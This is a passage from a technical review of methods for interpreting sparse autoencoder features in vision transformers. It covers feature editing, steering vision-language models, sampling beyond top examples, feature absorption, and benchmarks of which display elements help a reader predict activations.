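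The method then adds up the decoder directions of the highest-scoring features, weighted by sensitivity, and shifts the patch tokens in the resulting direction. In one example, increasing a CLS feature gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

To check the scores, the researchers edited individual patch features and measured the effect on the CLS feature. The average change was 7.70 for high-scoring features, 0.23 for random active ones and 0.01 for the lowest-scoring ones. High-scoring features tend to be more active, which makes the edits larger, but their effect was still greater as a share of the edit's size (1.94%, against 0.20% for random active features).

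In all three bird examples that were broken down, the highest-scoring patch feature was an "Elsewhere" feature, a kind that Fel and colleagues found fires around an object instead of on it. Editing it on every patch where it was active changed almost the whole image. So a set of patch features can control a CLS feature even if some of them don't represent a visible part of it.

### How often the edits worked

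Gu and colleagues passed the decoded picture through the vision transformer and SAE again to check whether the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction, because a picture that changes as expected doesn't show that the feature changed too.

| Type of feature | Moved the intended way | Kept rising with strength | Rank correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
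| CLS | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

An edit that moved the activation up or down at random would score about 50% in the first column, so 64.4% is a modest result for patch features. The measure counts only movement in the right direction, so some of the misses may be cases where the activation did not change at all. Still, more than a third of the edits did not have the intended effect on the feature.

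Gu and colleagues attribute the better result for CLS features to the complementary patch features that each CLS edit combines. However, the two kinds of edit are not fully comparable, because the method builds a CLS edit from gradients that point towards higher activation of the target feature, while a patch edit follows the feature's decoder direction, whether or not that raises the feature's activation in the final picture.

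An edit also loses much of its effect when it is decoded into an image and re-encoded. Editing one set of 256 patch features raised the target CLS feature by 99.8 inside the model, but by only 33.9 after re-encoding. The loss was worse when the researchers moved the tokens directly along the gradient, without using SAE features. The target rose by 342.5 inside the model, but after re-encoding it was 18.5 lower than without the edit, because the image had collapsed into artefacts.

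### What the image decoder may add

Gu and colleagues draw the picture with a decoder separate from the vision transformer. It belongs to a family called representation autoencoders, which *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced for image generation. The decoder learns to rebuild photographs from the vision transformer's tokens, while the transformer stays fixed. Training penalises differences between the rebuilt image and the original, both in their pixels and in how another network represents them. It also penalises anything that lets a further network distinguish the rebuilt image from a real photograph.

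That last penalty favors plausible pictures, and plausibility depends on what usually occurs together. If white tails usually come with dark wingtips in the training photographs, a decoder given a slightly whiter tail may also darken the wingtips. This could bring back the problem the edit was meant to solve, because the darker wingtips would come from patterns in the training photographs rather than from the feature.

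The decoder also has limited detail to work with, because Gu and colleagues' versions take tokens from the final layer only. Singh, Zheng and colleagues found in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) that adding the outputs of several late layers greatly improves reconstruction, because earlier layers keep finer spatial structure. With only the final layer, the decoder has to fill in more of the small detail itself, which is a drawback when judging something like the density of spots.

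Edited tokens may also be unlike anything the decoder received in training. Zheng and colleagues worried about a similar problem with generated tokens, so they trained their decoder on noisy ones to make it more tolerant. An edit at $\gamma = 4$ adds three times the feature's original contribution, which may produce a token that no real photograph would.

Comparing the edited picture with the decoded unedited one controls for the decoder's ordinary errors, but not for how it responds to the edit. A useful control would be to move the same patches equally far in a random direction and decode the result. If the tail turns white then too, the white tail is weak evidence of what the feature means. It also helps if an edit has the same effect in several photographs. Gu and colleagues show one patch feature that produces more green herbs in three pictures, and a CLS feature that makes the headlights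 of three cars taller and brighter.

### Watching the model's answer instead

Stevens and colleagues avoid the image decoder by watching what happens to a classification. They encode each patch token, save the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, change the feature's activation, decode with the SAE and add the saved part back. Despite the extra steps, this gives the same edited token as Gu and colleagues' formula when the activation changes by the same amount:

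$$x' = (x - \hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + \left(f_i' - f_i(x)\right) d_i$$

Here $f_i'$ is the new activation and $\hat{x}'$ is the SAE's reconstruction with that value.

For birds, they edited CLIP's tokens at layer 11 of 12 and used a simple classifier that was 79.9% accurate across 200 species. Suppressing the "blue feathers" feature changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed it from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing a feature for black necklace markings made the classifier mistake a Canada warbler for a Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

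These changes fit the labels well, but a change in the predicted species doesn't identify a single property. Blue jays also have a crest and Clark's nutcrackers don't, so suppressing a crest feature might produce the same error. The display makes a crest feature unlikely here, because the user found the feature by selecting the jay's wing.

Segmentation, in which a model labels every part of an image, gives a more detailed check. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature across a whole photograph in DINOv2, the labels on sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels hardly changed. Such edits can also correct a feature's name. Suppressing a "car" feature removed a van from the segmentation along with the cars, so the feature probably covers more kinds of vehicle than its name implies.

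The results show that a feature can affect the model's answer in the way its label predicts. The evidence is mostly individual examples, so we can't infer from it how often a label chosen from a display would pass such a test.

### Asking a language model what it sees

A classifier can answer only with the classes it has learned. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) get an open-ended answer from a vision-language model, which joins a vision transformer to a language model. They give the model a plain white image, steer the vision transformer by adding one feature's decoder direction to every token in it, and ask the language model to describe what is highlighted. This method requires no example photographs of the feature.

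They compared these descriptions with ones the same language model wrote from the feature's top five images. To score a description, they used an image generator to make pictures from it and measured how often such a picture activated the feature more strongly than a random ImageNet photograph did. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
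| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The top images worked better than steering alone, but combining the two worked best in both models. Steering therefore adds information that the images lack, though on this measure it doesn't replace them.

Steering seems most useful for features that respond to backgrounds. For one feature, the description from top images was of a bird perched on a branch amid blossoms, while the description from steering was of thin, tangled branches with dark berries. In each model, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For 125 of them, the description from heatmaps was of an animal and the one from steering was of a background. They chose these features because the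 methods disagreed, so the proportion doesn't show how common the mistake is across the dictionary.

Language models can also describe things that aren't there. Given the white image with no steering, two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described blank space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. To test whether such inventions explained the results, the researchers steered with random directions of the same length. These scored 0.439, compared with 0.691 for real features in the same test. The descriptions therefore depend on the feature, although any one of them could still be an invention.

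### What excites a feature and what the feature does

The scoring in Ferrando and colleagues' test may be slightly unfair to steering because it measures whether a description predicts what makes the feature fire. Steering shows what the rest of the model does once the feature is active, which can be different.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies two terms from neuroscience to image classifiers. A unit's receptive field is the input that activates it, and its projective field is the effect it has on the rest of the network. In the convolutional network they studied, a highly active unit could lower the score of the class that the network eventually chose. For example, a display might show such a unit firing on stripes in a photograph of a horse, but not that the unit lowers the score for "horse".

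An SAE feature's encoder row determines what makes it fire, and its decoder direction determines what it adds when it does. Training doesn't force the two to match, and later layers determine what effect the addition has. *From Activation to Intervention*, like the other editing studies, changes the activation directly and bypasses the encoder, so the edit alone can't show what normally makes the feature fire.

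The difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does is easiest to see in language models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature that fires on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature made the model write about hair, but none of the hair words it promoted were among the words that activated it most strongly. Few features scored well both for matching their inputs and for promoting the expected outputs. Those that matched their inputs were typical of early layers, while those that promoted the expected outputs were typical of late ones. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a feature's input and output meanings separately from a language model's weights, without collecting any examples.

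Many features in vision transformers have no clear effect on the output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set 12,000 features from one late layer of CLIP to a very high value, one at a time, and measured how the model's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Only 1,322 passed their threshold for being steerable. About 100 of these moved all the probability to a single concept. Among the rest of the 12,000, some did almost nothing and others spread their effect over hundreds or thousands of words.

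A feature may fail this test because CLIP's output doesn't depend on it, because it works only together with other features, or because the vocabulary has no word for it. Whatever the reason, the result is a problem for the claim that only changing a feature shows what it means. If a feature's meaning were its effect on the output, about nine in ten of these features would have no clear meaning, even if some of them fired reliably on gravel.

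The effect can also vary from one input to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from a language model in many different contexts and compared the changes in its predictions. The changes rarely pointed in the same direction. They were more consistent for features linked to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, and mostly scattered for features involved in operations such as copying an earlier word, where the effect depends on which word the model is copying. By the same reasoning, a single edited photograph is weak evidence about a visual feature.

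### Why an intervention still needs a display

Defenders of displays can reply that an experiment needs something to test. The label "blue feathers" came from the display, and without it a change from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker would be much harder to interpret. The researcher also needs a reason to edit one of the 24,576 features rather than another.

Gu and colleagues also rely on activations, which they use to choose the photographs and patches to edit. They show the edited pictures alongside the usual examples and heatmaps. In most of their tests, adding the edited pictures modestly improved an AI reader's predictions of when a feature would fire.

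Ferrando and colleagues provide a partial exception, because steering a feature on a white image gives a first guess at its meaning without any display of example images. But they also found that descriptions from top images scored better when steering led to a similar description. A researcher with thousands of labels could therefore save effort by steering every feature once, keeping the labels on which the two methods agree, and using edited photographs only for the rest.

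## Whether the strongest examples stand for the whole feature

Attribution maps, edited photographs and ordinary displays mostly start from the few images on which a feature fires most strongly. People label the feature from these examples, which come from one set of images, but usually apply the label to every activation.

### Sixteen firings out of 40,000

Suppose a feature fires on 40,000 patches, and the 16 strongest, 0.04% of the total, all show gravel. A random sample that small can still be informative, but the software picked these 16 because they activated the feature most strongly. The grid of top examples would look the same even if the other 39,984 patches all showed something else.

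Now suppose a researcher draws 20 of the 40,000 firings at random and all 20 show gravel. If a share $q$ of the firings did not show gravel, the chance of drawing 20 that all did would be $(1-q)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If more than about 14% of the firings didn't fit the label, a random sample of 20 would have less than a 5% chance of containing only firings that fit. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 14%. More than 5,000 firings could still be on something else, but the researcher couldn't get even this limit from the top 16.

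If all $n$ sampled firings fit, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about 60 firings to get below 5% and about 300 to get below 1%. If one of the 20 doesn't fit, the limit rises to about 22%.

### Precision and recall

A label can go wrong in two ways. The feature may fire on things other than gravel, or it may fail to fire on gravel. Precision measures the first problem and recall the second:

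$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{gravel patches where it fires}}{\text{all patches where it fires}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gravel patches where it fires}}{\text{all gravel patches}}$$

(In the "pet" and "animal" example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the two words have the opposite meanings, because that paper treats the label as a prediction of the firings. Here the feature is a detector for whatever the label names.)

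Both numbers depend on how strong an activation has to be to count. Here is an imaginary breakdown of the 40,000 firings:

| Activation | Firings | Share showing gravel | Gravel firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| 4 to 6 | 3,600 | 95% | 3,420 |
| 2 to 4 | 12,000 | 70% | 8,400 |
| 0 to 2 | 24,000 | 40% | 9,600 |

If every activation above zero counts, 21,820 of the 40,000 firings show gravel, a precision of 55%. If the image set contains 30,000 gravel patches, recall is 73%. Counting only activations above 4 raises precision to 95.5% but cuts recall to 13%. The 16 strongest examples all come from the top row, so they look perfect at either threshold.

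A grid of examples can't show recall. If the feature misses a patch of gravel, its activation there is zero, so the patch never enters the ranking. Heatmaps show a few misses, such as a dark stretch of gravel beside a bright one, but only in photographs where the feature also fired strongly.

The resulting label is usually too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a language feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the label will be "Tom", and a test on the same dataset will give it a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers turned some of their labels into search patterns and compared the matches with where the features fired. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

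### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Low recall can come from a labelling mistake, or from the SAE dividing one concept among several features, so that no single feature covers it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this division can happen. In feature splitting, each feature covers part of the concept. For example, one might fire on wet gravel and another on dry gravel, with no feature for gravel in general. In feature absorption, a general feature exists but fails to fire on some cases, which more specialised features cover.

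Absorption occurs because training rewards sparsity. Suppose the model represents "dog" and "Dalmatian" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a token contains one unit of each. With a separate feature for each direction, the SAE needs two activations of 1, which sum to 2. But if the Dalmatian feature's decoder direction points halfway between the two, a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ reconstructs the same vector. This lowers the penalty on activity, and in a TopK SAE it frees one place for another feature. So the SAE may learn a "dog" feature that does not activate on Dalmatians. Its grid would be full of other dogs, and few readers would notice that Dalmatians were missing.

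*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains how researchers measure absorption in language models. They train a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as words beginning with S, from the model's vectors, and find the SAE feature that best represents it. Then they look for words that the classifier gets right but that don't activate this feature. They count such a word as absorbed if it activates another feature that points in nearly the same direction as the classifier. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature fires on seven of ten words that begin with S, and other features cover the remaining three, so the main feature's recall is 70% and the absorption is 30%. ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy, so researchers could test a "dog" feature on each breed in a similar way.

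For images, Klotz and colleagues compare features with attributes that people have annotated. For each attribute, they find the single feature whose firings match it best, as scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They also build a group of features by repeatedly adding the one that best covers the images the group has missed, until F1 stops improving. In SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. Some of that gain is built in, because the procedure keeps a new feature only if it improves the score.

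TopK SAEs can lose recall in another way. A feature can have a positive score on a token and still be set to zero because $k$ other features scored higher (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*). A gravel feature might therefore fire on a plain gravel path but not on gravel in a more complicated scene.

### An illusion in a language model

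Work on text first clearly showed that a unit's top examples can suggest different meanings in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model, and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its final layer.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia text described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one of these sources would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

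Two annotators independently found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But as with neuron 221, the patterns differed between sources, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different neighbourhood for each source. Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to be alike, so the top ten share a theme whether or not the neuron represents it. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. A later study, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), attributes the conflicting readings to subtle polysemanticity.

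They also looked beyond the top ten by sorting each source's sentences into five equal groups by activation and counting how often particular words appeared in each. Within a single source, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but the trend was consistent in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs. Some directions do seem to have a stable meaning, but most of the trends held only within one kind of text.

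Unusual inputs were part of the problem. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, but removing them didn't eliminate the illusion.

### Does the same thing happen with images?

The problem may be milder in vision SAEs. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and whole sentences, but SAE features are meant to be more specific than neurons, and a patch shows less than a sentence expresses. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that a patch of a dog's ear allows only a few related readings, such as its shape, colour or texture, whereas a word can have many unrelated roles. Their argument concerns patches of the input, so it is weaker for a token that has taken in information from the whole picture.

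The top images of different features also seem to overlap very little. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the 16 strongest images for each of about 12,000 features and found that only about 0.02% of pairs of features shared even one image. Unlike the odd Quora questions, a few odd photographs were clearly not filling most of the grids.

Limited evidence suggests that features can keep their meaning when the image set changes. Lim and colleagues report that the hockey feature's top images in a new dataset made sense only if the dataset contained the concept, and that their features generally behave this way. *CytoSAE* (2025), which applies an SAE to images of blood cells, found that its features kept their meaning across four datasets. Both judgements were qualitative, and *CytoSAE* concentrated on features with high average activations,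 which may be more stable.

A biased image set can also mislead readers about a feature, even when the feature itself is unchanged. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) estimates that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% are underwater. If a feature fires on these turtles, about 12 of 16 typical examples will show a beach. To find out whether the beach affects the feature's activation, a reader needs images of turtles in the sea and of beaches without turtles.

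For some vision features, even the strongest examples are mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores each feature by how similar its activating images are, and its image grids range from nearly uniform to miscellaneous as the score falls. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), the example images for a football feature include some unrelated to football. A reader can at least see such mixtures in the grid.

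A mixture that appears only at lower activations is harder to detect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes one in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Neuron 136 in the last block activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals, so its strongest images would support the label "snow" without revealing the response to dogs. Neuron 140 is less of a problem because it responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different activation levels.

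The design of an SAE allows the same pattern in its features, although they should be cleaner than those neurons. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a feature in a ReLU SAE fires on every token on one side of a flat boundary. Its activation is proportional to the token's distance from that boundary, so the strongest examples are the tokens farthest from it. Tokens nearer the boundary may be quite different. In one of the paper's illustrations, a single feature covers both tigers and cars.

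### Pictures that mislead on purpose

Someone with access to a network can also make its visualisations misleading deliberately. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that they could alter a network so that the images synthesised for its units showed almost anything they chose, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than half a percentage point.

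Even in unaltered networks, synthesised images activated rather different units on their way through the network than natural photographs of the same class did, so they are doubtful evidence about how the network handles photographs.

Neither result applies directly to a grid of real photographs. The manipulation depends on the network treating synthesised images differently from natural ones, and the grid shows how a feature responded to natural images.

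Like a set of synthesised images, a grid of real images tests very little of the feature's behaviour. In principle, a feature's response to 16 photographs could change without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy. Choosing a flattering image set is also much easier than altering a network. An auditor who doesn't trust the supplier of a display should therefore choose the images independently and include firings picked at random.

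### Do strong activations matter most?

A defender of top examples could still argue that weak activations hardly matter. An activation of 8 adds four times as much to the reconstruction as an activation of 2. If the weak activations are mostly noise, a label that describes the strong ones describes what the model uses.

Some evidence suggests that stronger activations are more meaningful. Choi and Lim used SAE features to predict annotated attributes in six datasets, covering objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. The average area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.76. A high value means that images with stronger activations are more likely to have the attribute. However, the average F1 was 0.72, and a feature with equal precision and recall at that score would be wrong on 28% of its firings and miss 28% of the images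 that have the attribute.

But strong activations are also rare. In the imaginary gravel feature, the 16 strongest sum to at most 128. If we count each activation at the middle of its band, all 40,000 sum to about 80,800. The top 16 make up less than 0.2% of that total, and even the 4,000 activations above 4 make up only about a quarter.

Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the accuracy and loss (the network's prediction error) changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then calculated how much of the total change came from the images that activated the neuron most.

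| Most activating images | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The defence is partly right, because each of the top 15 images accounts for nearly nine times as much of the neuron's impact as an average image does. But together, the 15 account for only about a quarter of one percent of that impact.

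The figures for SAE features would probably be more concentrated. An SAE feature is already zero on most images, so setting it to zero there changes nothing, and all of its impact comes from the images where it fires. How that impact divides between strong and weak activations is an open question. A researcher could test this by setting the feature to zero in one activation band at a time and comparing the effects on the output. If activations below 2 had almost no effect, it would be reasonable to ignore them when writing the label.

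Zhang and Wang compared features within language-model SAEs and found that those contributing the largest share of total activation were less interpretable than the others and more often redundant.

### Better samples and what they cost

**Random firings** give the 14% limit calculated earlier and are easy to collect. Software that already keeps a list of the strongest activations can also give each firing a random number and keep the 20 with the highest numbers. For a dictionary of 24,576 features, storing full heatmaps for these adds about 96 million values, or 16% of what saev already stores for its top 128. The added reading time is a bigger burden than the storage. For the 6,600 features in the residual replacement study, 20 more patches each would have required looking at another 132,000 patches.

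The sample has to come from inputs on which the feature fires. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of the text. Twenty random words would have a 0.2% chance of including at least one firing. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tests labels for vision features on five top images and five random ones, which leaves mid-strength activations largely unexamined.

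**Several activation levels.** Random firings are mostly weak, so a separate sample from each band gives a better picture of how the meaning changes. The bands then need weighting by size. Suppose ten patches from each band of the gravel feature include 10, 10, 7 and 4 that show gravel, from the strongest band to the weakest. The plain average is 78%, but the weakest band contains 60% of all firings. The weighted estimate is

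$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.7 + 0.60 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

If the content changes from band to band, one name may not be enough. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron with a weighted list of concepts instead. The list for neuron 136 begins with snowmobiles, skis and sleds. Such a list is more accurate than a single name but harder to remember or search for.

**A histogram of activations** takes almost no effort to make and shows where the examples sit in the range. Two separate humps are a reason to look for two meanings, although a single hump doesn't rule them out. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that groups examples by activation and shows the model's average prediction for each group. The same plot for images would show whether weak and strong activations go with the same predictions, but not whether the feature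 causes those predictions.

**Near misses** are images that resemble the examples but don't activate the feature. They are the only addition here that is directly relevant to recall. Gu and colleagues found that low-activation images help an AI reader predict a feature's response. Their test uses pairs of photographs that are close in the model's vector space but have very different activations. To estimate recall numerically, a researcher also needs a set of images in which someone has marked all the gravel. Annotation is expensive, and using another model to find the gravel introduces that model's mistakes.

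If ten of the 16 examples are copies of one photograph, the grid has only seven different pictures. Software can remove near-duplicates by comparing the images' vectors, but too strict a threshold will also remove different photographs of the same thing, which are what a very specific feature should produce.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a feature on a second dataset, which for a vision transformer means running the model and the SAE over a new set of images. Some features may not fire on any of the new images. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which took the ten strongest sentences from each of four text collections, had to restrict one of its experiments to features that were active in all four. Another check, which takes less computation, is to use one varied collection and count how many of its sources supply the top examples, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in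 Transformers* (2024) does for text. If all 16 examples come from the same source, a second image set is probably worth running.

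## Which parts of the display help a reader predict the feature

Random firings, near misses, attribution maps and edited photographs all take time to make and read. Researchers can find out which are worth adding to the usual examples and heatmaps by showing readers different parts of a display and measuring how well they predict the feature's response to new images.

Borowski and colleagues ran a test like this with people, using photographs with very high and very low activations. Such photographs often differ in obvious ways. Gu and colleagues made the choice harder by pairing photographs that the vision transformer represents as similar.

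### Choosing between two similar photographs

Each question in their benchmark shows two photographs that were not part of the explanation. One activates the feature strongly and the other hardly at all. The reader gets an explanation of the feature and answers A or B, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each pair has to meet four conditions:

- The two images' vectors are more alike than those of 99% of randomly drawn pairs.
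- The stronger image is above the 85th percentile of the feature's activations.
- The weaker image's activation is less than 15% of the stronger one's.
- The two activations are at least 60 percentile points apart for DINOv3, or 50 for SigLIP 2.

For example, if the stronger image has an activation of 8, its partner's activation must be below 1.2. Two photographs of similar sparrows could form a pair if only one bird has the marking that the feature responds to.

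Gu and colleagues used two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four image datasets (NABirds and CUB, which are both bird datasets, Cars, and ImageNet). For each of the eight model-dataset combinations, they randomly drew 1,000 qualifying features and made five pairs per feature. The reader was GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

The model received one of five explanations. One was a one-sentence description that it had written from the strongest examples. The other four all showed the strongest examples with heatmaps. One of these showed nothing else, one added edited images (decoded after turning the feature down and up), one added low-activation images, and one added both.

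| Setting | Text | Strongest | Strongest + edited | Strongest + low | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
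| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

For NABirds with DINOv3, adding low-activation images raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%, while adding edited images raised it only to 68.2%. To judge these gains, we need the standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 5,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.7 points for each figure and 0.9 points for the difference between two figures, if we treat the runs as independent. The gain is about seven standard errors for low-activation images and about two for edited images.

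Low-activation images helped in all eight settings, by 3.9 to 6.9 points on birds and cars and by about 2 points on ImageNet. They take little extra work to add, because the software has already computed the activations.

The instructions to the reader make the size of this gain a little uncertain. They describe a photograph and a heatmap for each example when the strongest examples appear alone, but mention only photographs when low-activation images are added. The paper says elsewhere that heatmaps accompany the strongest examples. If the heatmaps were missing, the reader reached 73.0% without them, and the contrast with low-activation images may add more than 6.7 points. The edited images would then account for only part of the rise from 73.0% to 74.8%, because the heatmaps returned at the same step.

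### Why contrast helps

Every photograph in NABirds shows a bird, so a feature's strongest examples share many details unrelated to the feature, such as beaks, feathers and often a branch. Low-activation images also show these, so the reader can rule out those details. ImageNet photographs have less in common, which probably explains why the gain there was smaller.

People also use the contrast between strong and weak examples. A few of Borowski and colleagues' participants called this comparison a crucial clue, because once they had recognised the weak test image, they could choose the other. The researchers' second experiment therefore compared displays with and without weak examples.

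That strategy can work even if the reader has no idea what the feature represents. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating images make it obvious that a unit does not detect corn, but the strongly activating images have no clear theme.

Elimination can also distort comparisons between models. In the older test, people scored 83% on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 80% on a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues found that people scored 60.0% and 53.6%, respectively, with uninformative examples. The gain over that baseline is 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the vision transformer, which reverses their order.

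Matched pairs are much harder to solve by elimination. If both test photographs show similar sparrows, knowing that the feature does not detect corn does not help a reader choose between them. The gains in Gu and colleagues' benchmark are therefore better evidence that contrast helps a reader identify the feature itself.

Gu and colleagues used the images with the lowest activations as their low-activation examples. A sparse feature is zero on most images, so many of these examples may have looked nothing like the strongest ones. Near misses would probably help more. The weaker image in every test pair of the benchmark is a near miss, but they did not try these images as explanations.

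### Edited images can help or hurt

On birds and cars, adding edited images to the strongest examples raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points. When the reader already had low-activation images, edited images added 1.1 to 1.8 points. Many of these gains are too small to be convincing on their own, but all twelve are positive.

On ImageNet with DINOv3, edited images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. This drop is more than three standard errors and is the largest change that edited images caused in any setting. When low-activation images were also present, the drop was 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. With SigLIP 2, edited images raised accuracy slightly in both comparisons.

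Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the right answer easier to find from ordinary examples. This explains why edited images would add little, but not why they would make the reader's answers worse. The ImageNet edits themselves may have been worse. ImageNet's SAE had the highest reconstruction error of the four DINOv3 SAEs (114.6, against 62.2 to 75.5 for the others), and Gu and colleagues consider it less fully trained. The instructions also told the reader to look for a property that both the heatmap and the edit supported, so an edit that changed something else could have led the reader away from a correct first impression.

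Edited images also require a decoder trained for the particular vision transformer. They seem worth the extra work for features that differ in subtle ways, such as the markings of similar birds, once the display includes low-activation images. There is little reason yet to include them by default for ordinary photographs.

### Outlines and heatmap overlays

Gu and colleagues compared two ways of marking where a feature fires, using 200 NABirds features and 1,000 pairs. One draws a coloured contour around the most active patches, and the other overlays the whole image with colours from blue (low) to red (high).

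| Marking | Strongest examples | With edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Contour | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| Overlay | 70.6 | 72.1 |

The overlay did better in both columns, but with only 1,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly 1.5 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.670 \times 0.330}{1000} + \frac{0.706 \times 0.294}{1000}} \approx 0.021$$

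or 2.1 points. The gap of 3.6 points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of two. The gap with edited images, 1.6 points, is less than one.

A paired analysis could give a firmer answer if both runs used the same pairs. It would use only the pairs that one run got right and the other got wrong. If there were 200 of these, split 118 to 82 in favour of the overlay, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. If there were 400, split 218 to 182, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors. Gu and colleagues don't report the split. The five pairs for each feature are also likely to be easy or hard together, which makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

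Overlays are plausibly more helpful than outlines, because an overlay shows how strongly each patch activates the feature, while an outline shows only which patches are above some level. Gu and colleagues suggest that this matters most when a feature fires on a large part of the image. Their display puts the plain photograph next to the overlay, so readers can still see what the colours cover. An outline might still work better in a display with room for only one picture per example.

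### One sentence or the pictures themselves

In the main benchmark, the strongest examples scored higher than the sentence written from them in all eight settings, by 0.6 to 5.9 points. Gu and colleagues then had the model write a sentence from each kind of evidence and compared it with the images, again on 200 NABirds features with DINOv3.

| Evidence | One-sentence description | Images |
|---|---|---|
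| Strongest examples | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Strongest + edited | 64.7 | 65.4 |
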